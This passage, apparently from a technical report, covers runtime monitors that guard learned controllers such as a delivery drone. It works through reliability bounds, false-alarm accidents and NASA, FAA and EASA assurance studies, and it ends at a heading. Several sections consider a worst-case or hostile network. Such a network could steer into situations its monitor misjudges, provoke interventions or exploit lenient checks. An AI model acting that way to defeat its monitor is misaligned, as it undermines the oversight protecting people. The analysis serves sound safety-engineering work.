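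Successful tests can still support predictions about the near future. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state before testing how confident they are that a system has no faults. They may not know how often a faulty system would fail, so the calculation uses the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because the tests would probably have revealed a fault that often caused failures, and a fault that almost never caused them would rarely matter.

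Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that the drone's monitor is perfect and then test it for t₀ hours without a failure. For a failure rate λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is

(0.95 + 0.05 e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / (0.95 + 0.05 e^(−λt₀))

and the method takes the λ that makes this smallest. With 2,000 test hours, the results compare as follows with the earlier formula, which assumes no prior knowledge:

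| Further hours | Risk of a failure with no prior knowledge | Highest risk with 95% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 91% | 3.6% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 4.2% |

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with 95 per cent prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely, and the third row is consistent with this. But the engineers' confidence before any testing already limited the risk of failure to 5 per cent over any period, so the 2,000 hours of testing lower the risk much more for the next few hundred hours than for the next 50,000.

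An operator can therefore start small and build up, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If a new fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin. The first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second year. Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies on tests and accumulating experience alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence, though he points out that early users face a higher estimated risk. They reply that the estimated risk must be tolerable from the first day. As with testing alone, a software update or a new site can undermine the prediction.

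### Monitors that are almost perfect or known to be imperfect

Because tests cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails, Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. A system is "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is below a small number ε. For a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99 per cent chance of no failure in its whole life. If P now stands for the probability that the secondary system is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

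P(no shutdown when needed) ≤ ε × (1 − P) + P_A × P

The new first term allows for rare failures of a quasi-perfect system, but test results can strengthen the claim more. For some values, the final bound is less pessimistic than the one based on perfection.

For a monitored model, this change creates a problem that does not arise with a reactor. A perfect monitor works against every possible model, but ε is an average over the situations the monitor is expected to face. A network that kept steering the drone into the rare situations its monitor gets wrong could make the monitor fail at a rate far above ε. Test hours have a similar limitation because they reflect how a particular network flies. Engineers who use either figure are therefore relying, to some extent, on the model to behave well.

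A claim of perfection is implausible for many monitors, particularly those that use learned perception. P is then 1, and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the unguarded model. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes an alternative that S. Kaczmarek published in 2026. It treats the monitor as a sensor with measured rates of missed violations and false alarms and a measured distribution of delays, and uses these to bound the risk of failure over a limited period. The delays matter because a late detection can be as bad as none. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of the drone's approaches to the line and detects another 0.5 per cent too late to stop, it fails on 1.5 per cent.

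Measured rates bring back the problem of hard situations, since a monitor that fails on 1.5 per cent of ordinary approaches may fail on many more in fog. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a term for this kind of mismatch in its bound:

P(missed failure) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

Here δ is the target miss rate, N is the number of recorded examples used to set the alarm threshold, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much operating conditions differ from those in the recordings. With δ = 0.01 and N = 99, the first two terms add up to 2 per cent. If TV is 0.3, the bound is 32 per cent. More recordings of the same kind would not reduce TV, and engineers can hardly measure it for conditions they have not yet met. Measured rates also do not cover an attacker who chooses the readings, because the resulting errors follow no fixed rate.

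### How much weight the numbers can bear

Some of the strongest reservations come from people who developed these methods. Littlewood and Rushby wrote that nobody had experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they therefore had little idea what values assessors would choose in practice. They suggest thinking of P as the share of faulty programs among all those that similar teams might write for the same task. Nobody will write a thousand monitors for the drone to measure that share, so a P of 10⁻³ is a judgement. They justify small values partly by the good record of aircraft software built to the highest assurance levels. Zhao and colleagues add that assessors can usually describe only part of their prior beliefs, and that calculations which allow for this often give results too pessimistic to be useful.

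Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise using a single failure probability for a learned component, because its performance may depend strongly on conditions such as rain or darkness. They estimate a separate probability for each combination of conditions and weight the results by how often each occurs. Their test on a network that detects people and vehicles revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had hidden. For the drone, this method would show that an F of 10⁻³ came mostly from clear days, but not whether the monitor fails in the same fog as the network.

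Herd and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compile sound statistics for a whole system. They report that industry neither has nor requires such evidence, and that safety cases instead combine numbers for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

The formula is still useful in such a case because it shows which estimates matter most. In the first row of the table of bounds, doubling P nearly doubles the result, while doubling M adds only about 9 per cent. When M is 10⁻⁵, the reverse is true. Assessors who cannot agree on exact values may still agree on which row is closest to the drone they are reviewing, and therefore on where the developer should look for better evidence.

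## False alarms and harmful interventions

The drone's monitor can overrule the network at any moment, including when nothing is wrong. This authority makes the monitor a source of hazards itself. If it brakes hard while another drone is following closely, the two may collide. The drone's claim tree covers interventions that fail or come too late, so it needs another branch for the harm that interventions can cause:

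6. The monitor's interventions do not injure anyone.
   - Interventions stay below a stated rate, including in the conditions where they would do most harm.
   - Braking, hovering and landing are safe wherever the monitor may trigger them, given who and what is nearby.
   - Nobody loosens or disables the monitor without revising the safety case.

Littlewood and Rushby's formula, given in the previous section, bounds the rate of false alarms and assigns a loss to them. Accident reports show how false alarms lead to such losses.

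### Flight 903: correct readings and a wrong rule

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was levelling off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB (1997), the crew let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled, then used the wrong recovery technique. The aircraft rolled steeply left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet. During the recovery, the main cockpit displays went blank for two to three seconds, leaving the pilots with only their standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

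The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why. The computers that generated the displays also checked whether the incoming data was plausible. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, for example, the software treated the data as suspect, restarted the computer and ran a self-test. Flight 903 was rolling that fast, so the check rejected correct data.

The monitor worked as designed and its inputs were accurate. Littlewood and Rushby place the fault in the monitored property (though they describe the event as the reset of a data bus rather than of the display computers). Rapid rolling is a reasonable sign of bad data in normal flight, but not in a stall. The fallback was also wrong for the situation, because it removed the pilots' main instruments when they most needed them.

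The NTSB wanted Airbus to change the software so that such a reset could not happen during a loss of control. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a monitor was the right solution. One of their alternatives is to send checksums, which are extra numbers calculated from the data, so that the receiver can detect corruption directly instead of inferring it from the aircraft's motion.

According to Airbus, nobody had previously reported such a reset during a loss of control. The false-alarm rate per flight hour was therefore probably very low. But a fast enough roll always triggered a false alarm, so the average rate was a poor measure of the danger.

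### Learmonth: a sound rule and false readings

Many airliners have envelope protections, which can override the pilots to keep the aircraft within safe limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers needlessly pitched the nose down. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, traces the event to one of three units that supplied flight data. The unit had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid.

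The ATSB describes how the flight computers normally handled such errors:

1. They used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
2. If either angle strayed too far from the middle of the three values, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit's angle stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without first checking it for a sudden jump.

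The last step failed when one short spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. Unit 1 gave an angle of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. Two protections responded together and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt.

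The system monitored the right property, and lowering the nose is the correct response to a real stall, but the inputs were wrong and the software that should have screened them had a flaw. Redundancy did not help much. After the first dive, the system detected a fault and transferred control to other computers, but they used the same algorithm, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later. Each computer also had two channels programmed by different teams, but both teams worked from the same specification.

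Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, so if it flew slightly sideways, both could give similar wrong values. The middle of the three values would then be wrong even if sensor 1 was accurate. To protect against this error, the designers used a more complicated rule than taking the middle value, but that rule had a gap of its own.

Other features limited the harm a false alarm could cause. Below 500 feet, the main stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, by which time the computers would have rejected a unit with a lasting error. The second protection worked only at high speed, with the landing gear and flaps retracted. In Airbus's simulations of a false dive just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. Engineers can likewise restrict other monitors' interventions where a mistaken one would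 be most dangerous.

### San Francisco: leaving a safe state

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi braked, hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired to investigate for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, who was under the taxi.

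The car therefore acted on wrong information, because its record of its surroundings had the wrong type of collision and omitted the person beneath it. Pulling over was also the wrong fallback. It makes sense after a minor bump in moving traffic, but it is dangerous if someone may be under the car. The taxi had already reached a safer state by stopping, and it left that state by relying on the same perception system that had just misjudged the collision.

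A latched fallback would have kept the taxi stopped until someone had checked around and beneath it. Cruise later recalled its software so that its cars would remain stopped after a similar collision.

### When stopping gets in the way

Stopping can also cause harm. A driverless car that stops may protect its passengers but delay help for someone in a burning building. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in 2022 and 2023 in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, including cars that stopped in front of fire engines.

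Analysts can also miss this hazard by looking at too small a system. Bloomfield and Rushby call such harm a "system failure" because each part works correctly and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Analysts who consider only the car and the vehicles near it may conclude that stopping is safe, but they will reach a different conclusion if they also consider the fire station at the end of the street.

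The drone may be safe hovering beside the fence until an air ambulance needs to land on the site. The operator then needs a way to order the drone to land without going through the network. The safety case must show that this command works while the fallback is in control, and that someone will be available to give it.

A remote operator could similarly decide whether a stopped taxi should move, but the safety case would then depend on the operator's view of the scene, the radio link and the response time. If a network outage stopped a hundred taxis at once, a team that normally handled two or three might take too long to clear the road. So engineers need to consider interventions across the whole fleet as well as in a single vehicle.

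### How fighter jets avoid unwanted recoveries

Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets out of dives, is an example of a carefully designed intervention. It compares the aircraft's predicted escape path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it usually rolls the aircraft level and then pulls up. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* lists integrity checks both when the system determines whether to act and when it commands the manoeuvre.

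The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System set three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it cannot be sure that there is a danger or that acting would help. Frequent unwanted pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, and pilots who switch the system off lose its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

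The engineers reduced unwanted activations mainly by making the system more accurate. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions adjustments to the predicted flight paths, recovery manoeuvres, altitude margins and pilot's controls. These changes also increased protection. With more accurate predictions, the system needs a smaller safety margin, so it can wait longer before acting without increasing the risk of a crash.

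Engineers also had to decide whether pilots could override the system. According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, the test team at first let pilots do so at any time. The team changed its mind after tests over varied terrain, because even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. An override can therefore stop a necessary recovery as well as a mistaken one.

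Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter units. If the pull-ups were independent and typical of real recoveries, they support 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 550 would fail. But the flights averaged about 16 pull-ups each, so the crews must have triggered most of them deliberately. The tests are therefore much better evidence that recoveries work than that unwanted recoveries are rare.

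In the latest dated official count, from 2022, the US Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, which may be an earlier count. The Navy will begin installing the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

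This is strong evidence that automatic intervention can save lives, but the drone's designers cannot copy Auto GCAS's order of priorities. Auto GCAS can refrain from intervening when the danger is uncertain because a trained pilot is usually flying safely. An envelope argument cannot assume the same of the network, so the drone's monitor has to brake whenever it cannot rule out danger. The designers can still reduce false alarms with better sensors and more accurate limits, and they can choose a gentler fallback. If they made the monitor brake only when danger was certain, the safety case would again rely on the network.

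### The pressure to loosen a monitor

Suppose the drone's network heads for the road once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 50 hours. In 1,000 hours, the operator sees 21 interventions, of which 20 are false. If retraining then makes the network ten times safer, 200 of every 201 interventions will be false. The monitor has not got worse, but staff have even more reason to regard it as a nuisance.

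Loosening the monitor also has immediate benefits, while the harm may not appear for years. If the operator reduces the drone's switching distance from 29.4 metres to 24.4 metres, interventions become less frequent at once. Nothing else seems to change until the drone makes a worst-case approach and crosses the line at about 7 m/s.

Designers face pressure to limit false alarms even before a system enters service. Uber added a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. The A340's warning computer ignored a backup fuel alarm, probably for a similar reason. Both decisions reduced a visible nuisance but weakened protection in a rare emergency.

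The switching distance, the waiting time and the off switch should therefore be part of the safety case, and any change to them should need the same review as a change to the monitor's code. The operator should also record each time someone disables the monitor. If staff complain about false alarms, engineers should look for the cause before loosening the limit, because a looser limit would weaken the protection everywhere. If a receiver performs badly beside one metal roof, for example, a better antenna or a different flight path may solve the problem.

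### Measuring interventions and setting a limit

Engineers can count unnecessary interventions by saving the data from each intervention and rerunning the last few seconds in a simulator with the network still in control. If the simulated drone stays inside the boundary, the intervention was unnecessary. Some of these interventions come from faulty sensor readings, which better sensors can reduce. Others occur because the monitor is designed for the worst case and intervenes even when the network was about to turn the drone away. Reducing these requires a less conservative monitor or a network that flies the drone farther from the boundary.

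Before letting the monitor intervene, engineers can run it in shadow mode, recording when it would have intervened while a safety pilot supervises the drone. This gives an early estimate of the intervention rate without risking a harmful intervention. Shadow mode cannot show how the network behaves after regaining control, so engineers still need trials with the monitor connected.

The acceptable rate depends on how much harm an intervention can do. If f is the rate of each type of intervention, h is the chance that one injures someone, and H is the highest acceptable injury rate, the condition is

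f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … ≤ H

Suppose H is one injury per million flight hours, braking to a hover injures someone once in 100,000 times, and an emergency landing does so once in 1,000 times. If the monitor brakes the drone once in 100 hours and lands it once in 2,000 hours, these interventions cause 0.6 injuries per million flight hours, which is acceptable. Landings account for five-sixths of that risk, even though the drone brakes 20 times as often.

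The rates f must include necessary interventions, since these can also injure someone. This makes the second branch harder to separate from the network than the first. A hostile network could trigger three stops and a final landing on every flight, each time with about a one in 1,000 risk of injury. The operator can reduce h by closing the landing areas to people. Otherwise, the case relies partly on the network not provoking interventions, and engineers must measure the rate again after each retraining.

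Fortunately, this takes far less testing than proving that crossings are extremely rare. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, 1,000 test hours support the following limits:

| False alarms in 1,000 hours | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 in 330 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 500 hours | 1 in 160 hours |
| 4 | 1 in 250 hours | 1 in 110 hours |
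| 5 | 1 in 200 hours | 1 in 95 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 59 hours |

If the acceptance limit is one false alarm in 100 hours, the drone passes with four or fewer. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, use the term "nuisance budget". The drone's nuisance budget could be a second limit, based on how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they try to switch the system off. This limit may well be stricter than the one based on injuries.

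Much lower limits are again hard to confirm by testing. The certification rules for the A330 allowed a failure with "hazardous" effects, such as serious injuries to a few people, at most about once in 10 million flight hours. The ATSB found that the Learmonth flaw met this requirement, with one known event in 28 million hours. But a single event is also consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 6 million hours.

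An average rate can also hide false alarms that cluster in dangerous conditions, as Flight 903 showed. Suppose the drone has ten false alarms in 1,000 hours, nine of them during the 50 hours it spends in strong gusts. If one false alarm in 1,000 injures someone in gusts and one in a million does in calm air, the risk of injury is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Multiplying the average false-alarm rate by the average chance of injury over all flying hours gives a figure about 18 times too low. The acceptance limit should therefore apply separately to the conditions in which an intervention is most dangerous.

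The operator also needs to keep counting false alarms after approval. At one false alarm in 100 hours, a fleet that flies 50,000 hours a year should have about ten a week. The operator should investigate any week with more than 16, because that many would occur by chance in only about one week in 50. The operator should also investigate a sudden fall in interventions, because someone may have loosened the monitor, or a sensor fault may be keeping it from detecting real approaches.

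## How aviation authorities and researchers have applied the argument

Aviation already allows a less trusted system to operate most of the time if a trusted one backs it up. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) quotes an example from FAA guidance for small aircraft. An aircraft normally uses its electronic brakes because they perform better, although they do not meet all the requirements. The mechanical brakes are the backup, but they count as the primary system for certification because they meet the requirements.

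Monitors are also common. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) lists several in service, including Auto GCAS, engine health monitoring, and a satellite navigation check that compares redundant signals to find a faulty one. These systems monitor human pilots, engines and satellites. Using a neural network in place of the electronic brakes is still mostly at the research stage.

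### A guarded autoland on an electric air taxi

NASA and the FAA jointly funded Peterson and colleagues to find out whether runtime assurance could replace part of the ordinary certification process. That process, development assurance, requires developers to complete many activities, such as reviewing requirements and testing code against them. Higher assurance levels require more activities.

The study applies both approaches to a hypothetical aircraft based on a reference design by Uber. The aircraft would carry a pilot and four passengers up to 60 miles, with tilting propellers on the wing tips and a set of stacked rotors for vertical flight. The guarded function is its automatic landing system, or autoland.

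Peterson and colleagues assume that air taxi companies will begin with highly trained pilots and later hire pilots with much less training, who will need more automation. The aircraft therefore carries two sets of control software. The first is simple and leaves more of the flying to the pilot. It has a high assurance level and counts as the primary system. The second, the autoland, has a low assurance level, even though it normally controls the landing. A monitor and a switch, both with a high assurance level, hand control to the simple software if the autoland is about to break a safety limit.

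The monitor uses three nested regions. The largest is the envelope, reduced by a safety margin that Peterson and colleagues say is often a matter of judgement. Inside it is the recoverable set, the states from which the simple software can complete a recovery within a time limit. The smallest region allows for the worst command autoland could give before the next check, and the monitor switches to the simple software as soon as the aircraft leaves this region. The landing limits cover speed, separation from obstacles, and vortex ring state, in which a rotorcraft sinks into its own downwash and loses lift.

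To compare the two approaches, Peterson and colleagues counted the software activities each would require:

| Certification target | Ordinary process | With runtime assurance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for small aeroplanes | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Stricter rules for rotorcraft and European vertical-take-off aircraft | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |

Both approaches also need 110 activities at the level of the aircraft and its systems. The saving is small, probably because the developer still has to build a complete high-level control system and then add a monitor. The count also gives every activity equal weight. Peterson and colleagues expect that working out the monitor's limits will take substantial effort, and they recommend a study to measure it. If the limits are difficult to work out, doing so could easily take more work than the 32 activities saved.

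The larger benefit comes when the developer updates the autoland, because the monitor and the simple software stay the same and most of the work does not need repeating. In one hypothetical update, the number of activities fell by a factor of up to seven. The drone's developer wants the same freedom to retrain its network. The benefit is greatest for a company that expects to update its software often.

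Engineers still need a way to show that the monitor's limits are right for the aircraft, and Peterson and colleagues suggest investigating formal methods for this. A real aircraft would also have controllers at several levels, from individual motors to route planning. Earlier work for the US Air Force dealt with linked guarded controllers, but Peterson and colleagues recommend more research on running several at the same time. The study also did not take a project through to approval, so it doesn't show how an applicant and an authority would do this.

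The fallback also depends on the pilot. Peterson and colleagues consider a sudden switch to the simple software reasonable because the first pilots will be highly trained and familiar with it. A pilot with little training might not cope with the same switch close to the ground. They propose collecting data on the autoland during the early years, which could help to certify it later as a primary system for less skilled pilots. The argument would then only have postponed the need to trust the autoland.

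The autoland in the example uses dynamic inversion, a conventional technique that calculates commands from a model of the aircraft's motion. The study therefore supports the architecture in general but does not test it on a learned component.

### What NASA's recommendations leave in place

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations to inform the FAA and the bodies that write industry standards. They want engineers to assure the monitor to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and never to a lower level than the system it watches. They also recommend that:

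- conditions that make the monitored system fail should not disable the monitor or the fallback as well
- engineers should verify that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor could engage it
- engineers should check that the operating conditions they assumed for the monitor match the real ones.

Most of this agrees with the ASTM standard, F3269-21. The main disagreement is over assurance of the model itself. The standard promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but Brat and Pai state that runtime assurance does not "replace or eliminate" the duty to assure the monitored function.

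Their reasons are that safety has to hold for the whole aircraft and that evidence about the monitored function provides a second line of defence against unforeseen interactions. The ASTM standard also contains a warning against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor design, and Brat and Pai argue that judging whether a design is poor requires assurance objectives.

If the five claims have no gap, the monitor contains every possible command, and evidence about the network adds nothing to the claim that the drone stays on the site. But engineers may have missed a connection between the network and the brakes, and a well-built network is less likely to cause a failure through it. Brat and Pai's position is therefore a reasonable precaution for an airliner, where a missed connection could kill hundreds of people. It is harder to justify for a small drone, because the developer would have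 to gather new evidence after each retraining.

Brat and Pai agree with Fenn and colleagues, who concluded that a learned function behind a level A monitor must still reach at least level C. Pai is an author of both documents, so they are not independent. Brat and Pai describe their recommendations as preliminary. One gap they mention is that an aircraft's complex rules for changing modes could defeat the monitor and the fallback.

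### Taxiing by camera

The best-known standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers look for unintended functions partly by checking which parts of the code their tests have run. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this does not work for a neural network, because no part of its code corresponds to a particular requirement and running all of the code reveals little about what the network has learned. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace instead tried to stop unintended behaviour from affecting safety.

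Researchers worked on an experimental Boeing system as part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and a conventional controller steers it back towards the line. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this kind of task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

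In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that would make a neural-network taxiing system fail. In some of these conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway, so the system needed a guard to keep the aircraft within bounds. Retraining removed several of these failures.

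Cofer's team added three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up velocity readings from a GPS receiver | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection | Takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and corrects the GPS position |
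| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements from the last good position | Takes over if both other sources are missing |

A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues a normal, slow or halt command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some unnecessary stops, which can leave the aircraft blocking a runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs match them.

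To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the safe area.

These runs show that a guard can work without anyone diagnosing why the network fails. Cofer gives no number of runs or success rate, so the runs do not show how often the guard works. A badly trained network is also a milder test than the worst case, because its errors are systematic but not aimed at weaknesses in the monitors.

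A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. If they do, it can help lift a slow or halt command. This makes the guard more lenient based on a judgement about the network, which a worst-case network could exploit by failing on familiar images. The design is safe only if the other monitors can stop the aircraft again in time. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they largely can, because a satellite receiver measures the same quantity as the network and the aircraft can stop.

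### Guards that read the network

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a different guard for Boeing's taxiing network. The guard checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

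The team tested the network on 11,108 images, sorting its answers into five bands of position and three of heading. It chose the right position band for 62 per cent of the images and the right heading band for 70 per cent. The guard accepted 9,125 images, or 82 per cent, and the figures for these rose to 66 and 76 per cent. The network did worst where errors are most dangerous. When the aircraft was in the leftmost band, the network placed it in the central band in 38 per cent of all images and 32 per cent of those the guard accepted.

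Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how these errors would affect a taxiing aircraft, and found that the guard made it less likely to leave the taxiway. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The calculation assumes that each image has an 18 per cent chance of rejection, regardless of whether the previous one was rejected. Ten rejections in a row would then occur about three times in 100 million. But if low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next one too, so ten rejections in a row would be more common on a real aircraft.

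A guard of this kind makes failure less likely, but it cannot support a claim about every possible network because its rules come from one network. A developer would have to extract new rules after retraining, whereas the satellite monitor in Cofer's design would stay the same.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a check on a network that locates the corners of a runway in an image. The check compares those corners with the runway's known geometry and detects answers that do not fit. A wrong answer that is consistent with the geometry, such as the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, would presumably pass.

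Collins later applied its architecture to avoiding other aircraft. In Cofer (2023), *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a monitor predicts the paths that a neural planner and a backup planner would follow and chooses between them. The team again included a deliberately defective network. Separately, mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, but proved that it always turned away from aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. Such proofs are valuable, but each covers only one trained network.

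### The FAA's runway-alignment report

In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report by a team from GE (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). It concerns a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The team assigned the system level A because a failure could be catastrophic. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

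The proposed aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

The argument uses the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have three properties:

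- **Intent:** its specified behaviour is what people actually want from it.
- **Correctness:** it behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Most of the support for Intent and Correctness comes from work on the model before it enters service. The training data must match the conditions in which the aircraft will operate and include every known variation that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The trained network must be verified in a separate activity, with its own data, and then again on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute. Paul and colleagues call their approach primarily a design-time technique.

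Innocuity is harder to establish because nobody can trace parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and write a requirement to address each one. They conclude that no harmful part can then remain. This follows only if the list is complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove.

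Two safeguards operate during the landing. A filter in front of each network blocks images unlike the training data. The flight management system must also announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. These safeguards provide much less protection than the drone's monitor does:

- Three networks that make the same mistake will agree with each other. Night images could cause this, since the network's test error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions.
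- The comparison takes time. If the system ran ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would travel 60 metres before the announcement. (Both figures are illustrative.)
- An announcement does not steer the aircraft. The team's own hazard assessment classes the loss of steering as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering, so a filter that blocks all three images only exchanges one catastrophic failure for another.

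The design lacks a fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one that has just landed must keep steering while it slows down. A human pilot who is watching can take over. Paul and colleagues also consider a version without a pilot, which would need another way to steer, perhaps using satellite and inertial measurements. As it stands, the safety argument relies heavily on the model behaving correctly, so it is not an envelope argument.

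The evidence is also preliminary. The data came from a flight simulator and a single camera on the right wing, and the example network's input images are reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its test score combines errors in distance and heading into one number, which cannot be converted into a probability of leaving the runway. Paul and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to test whether a dataset is representative, how to estimate a network's failure probability, and how to detect its failures during operation. Until someone answers these questions, the argument is a plan for certifying such a system at level A but lacks the evidence needed to do so.

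### Europe's proposals

EASA has gone further towards formal rules, publishing a draft, NPA 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The draft proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that it will classify AI systems by their level of authority and adjust the assurance requirements based on the effect on safety.

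EASA's AI roadmap divides trustworthiness into trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or assure a model. A monitor with a fallback is an obvious way to reduce that risk. Because the roadmap treats mitigation separately from AI assurance, a monitor appears to supplement the evidence for the model rather than replace it.

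A monitor might still indirectly reduce the evidence required for a model. If the monitor prevents the model's errors from causing serious harm, the model has less effect on safety, so the requirements could be lower. EASA makes a similar allowance for AI tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified. That allowance may not cover the drone's network, though, because the boundary monitor checks only whether the drone can still stop before the line.

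How far a monitor could lower the requirements for a model depends on how the new framework is linked to existing aviation rules. EASA left that link to a second proposal planned for 2026, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported. When EASA summarised its approach for a conference in September 2026, it listed the first proposal and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, but no second proposal. In Europe, a developer therefore cannot yet count on such a reduction.

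### The joint standard for machine learning

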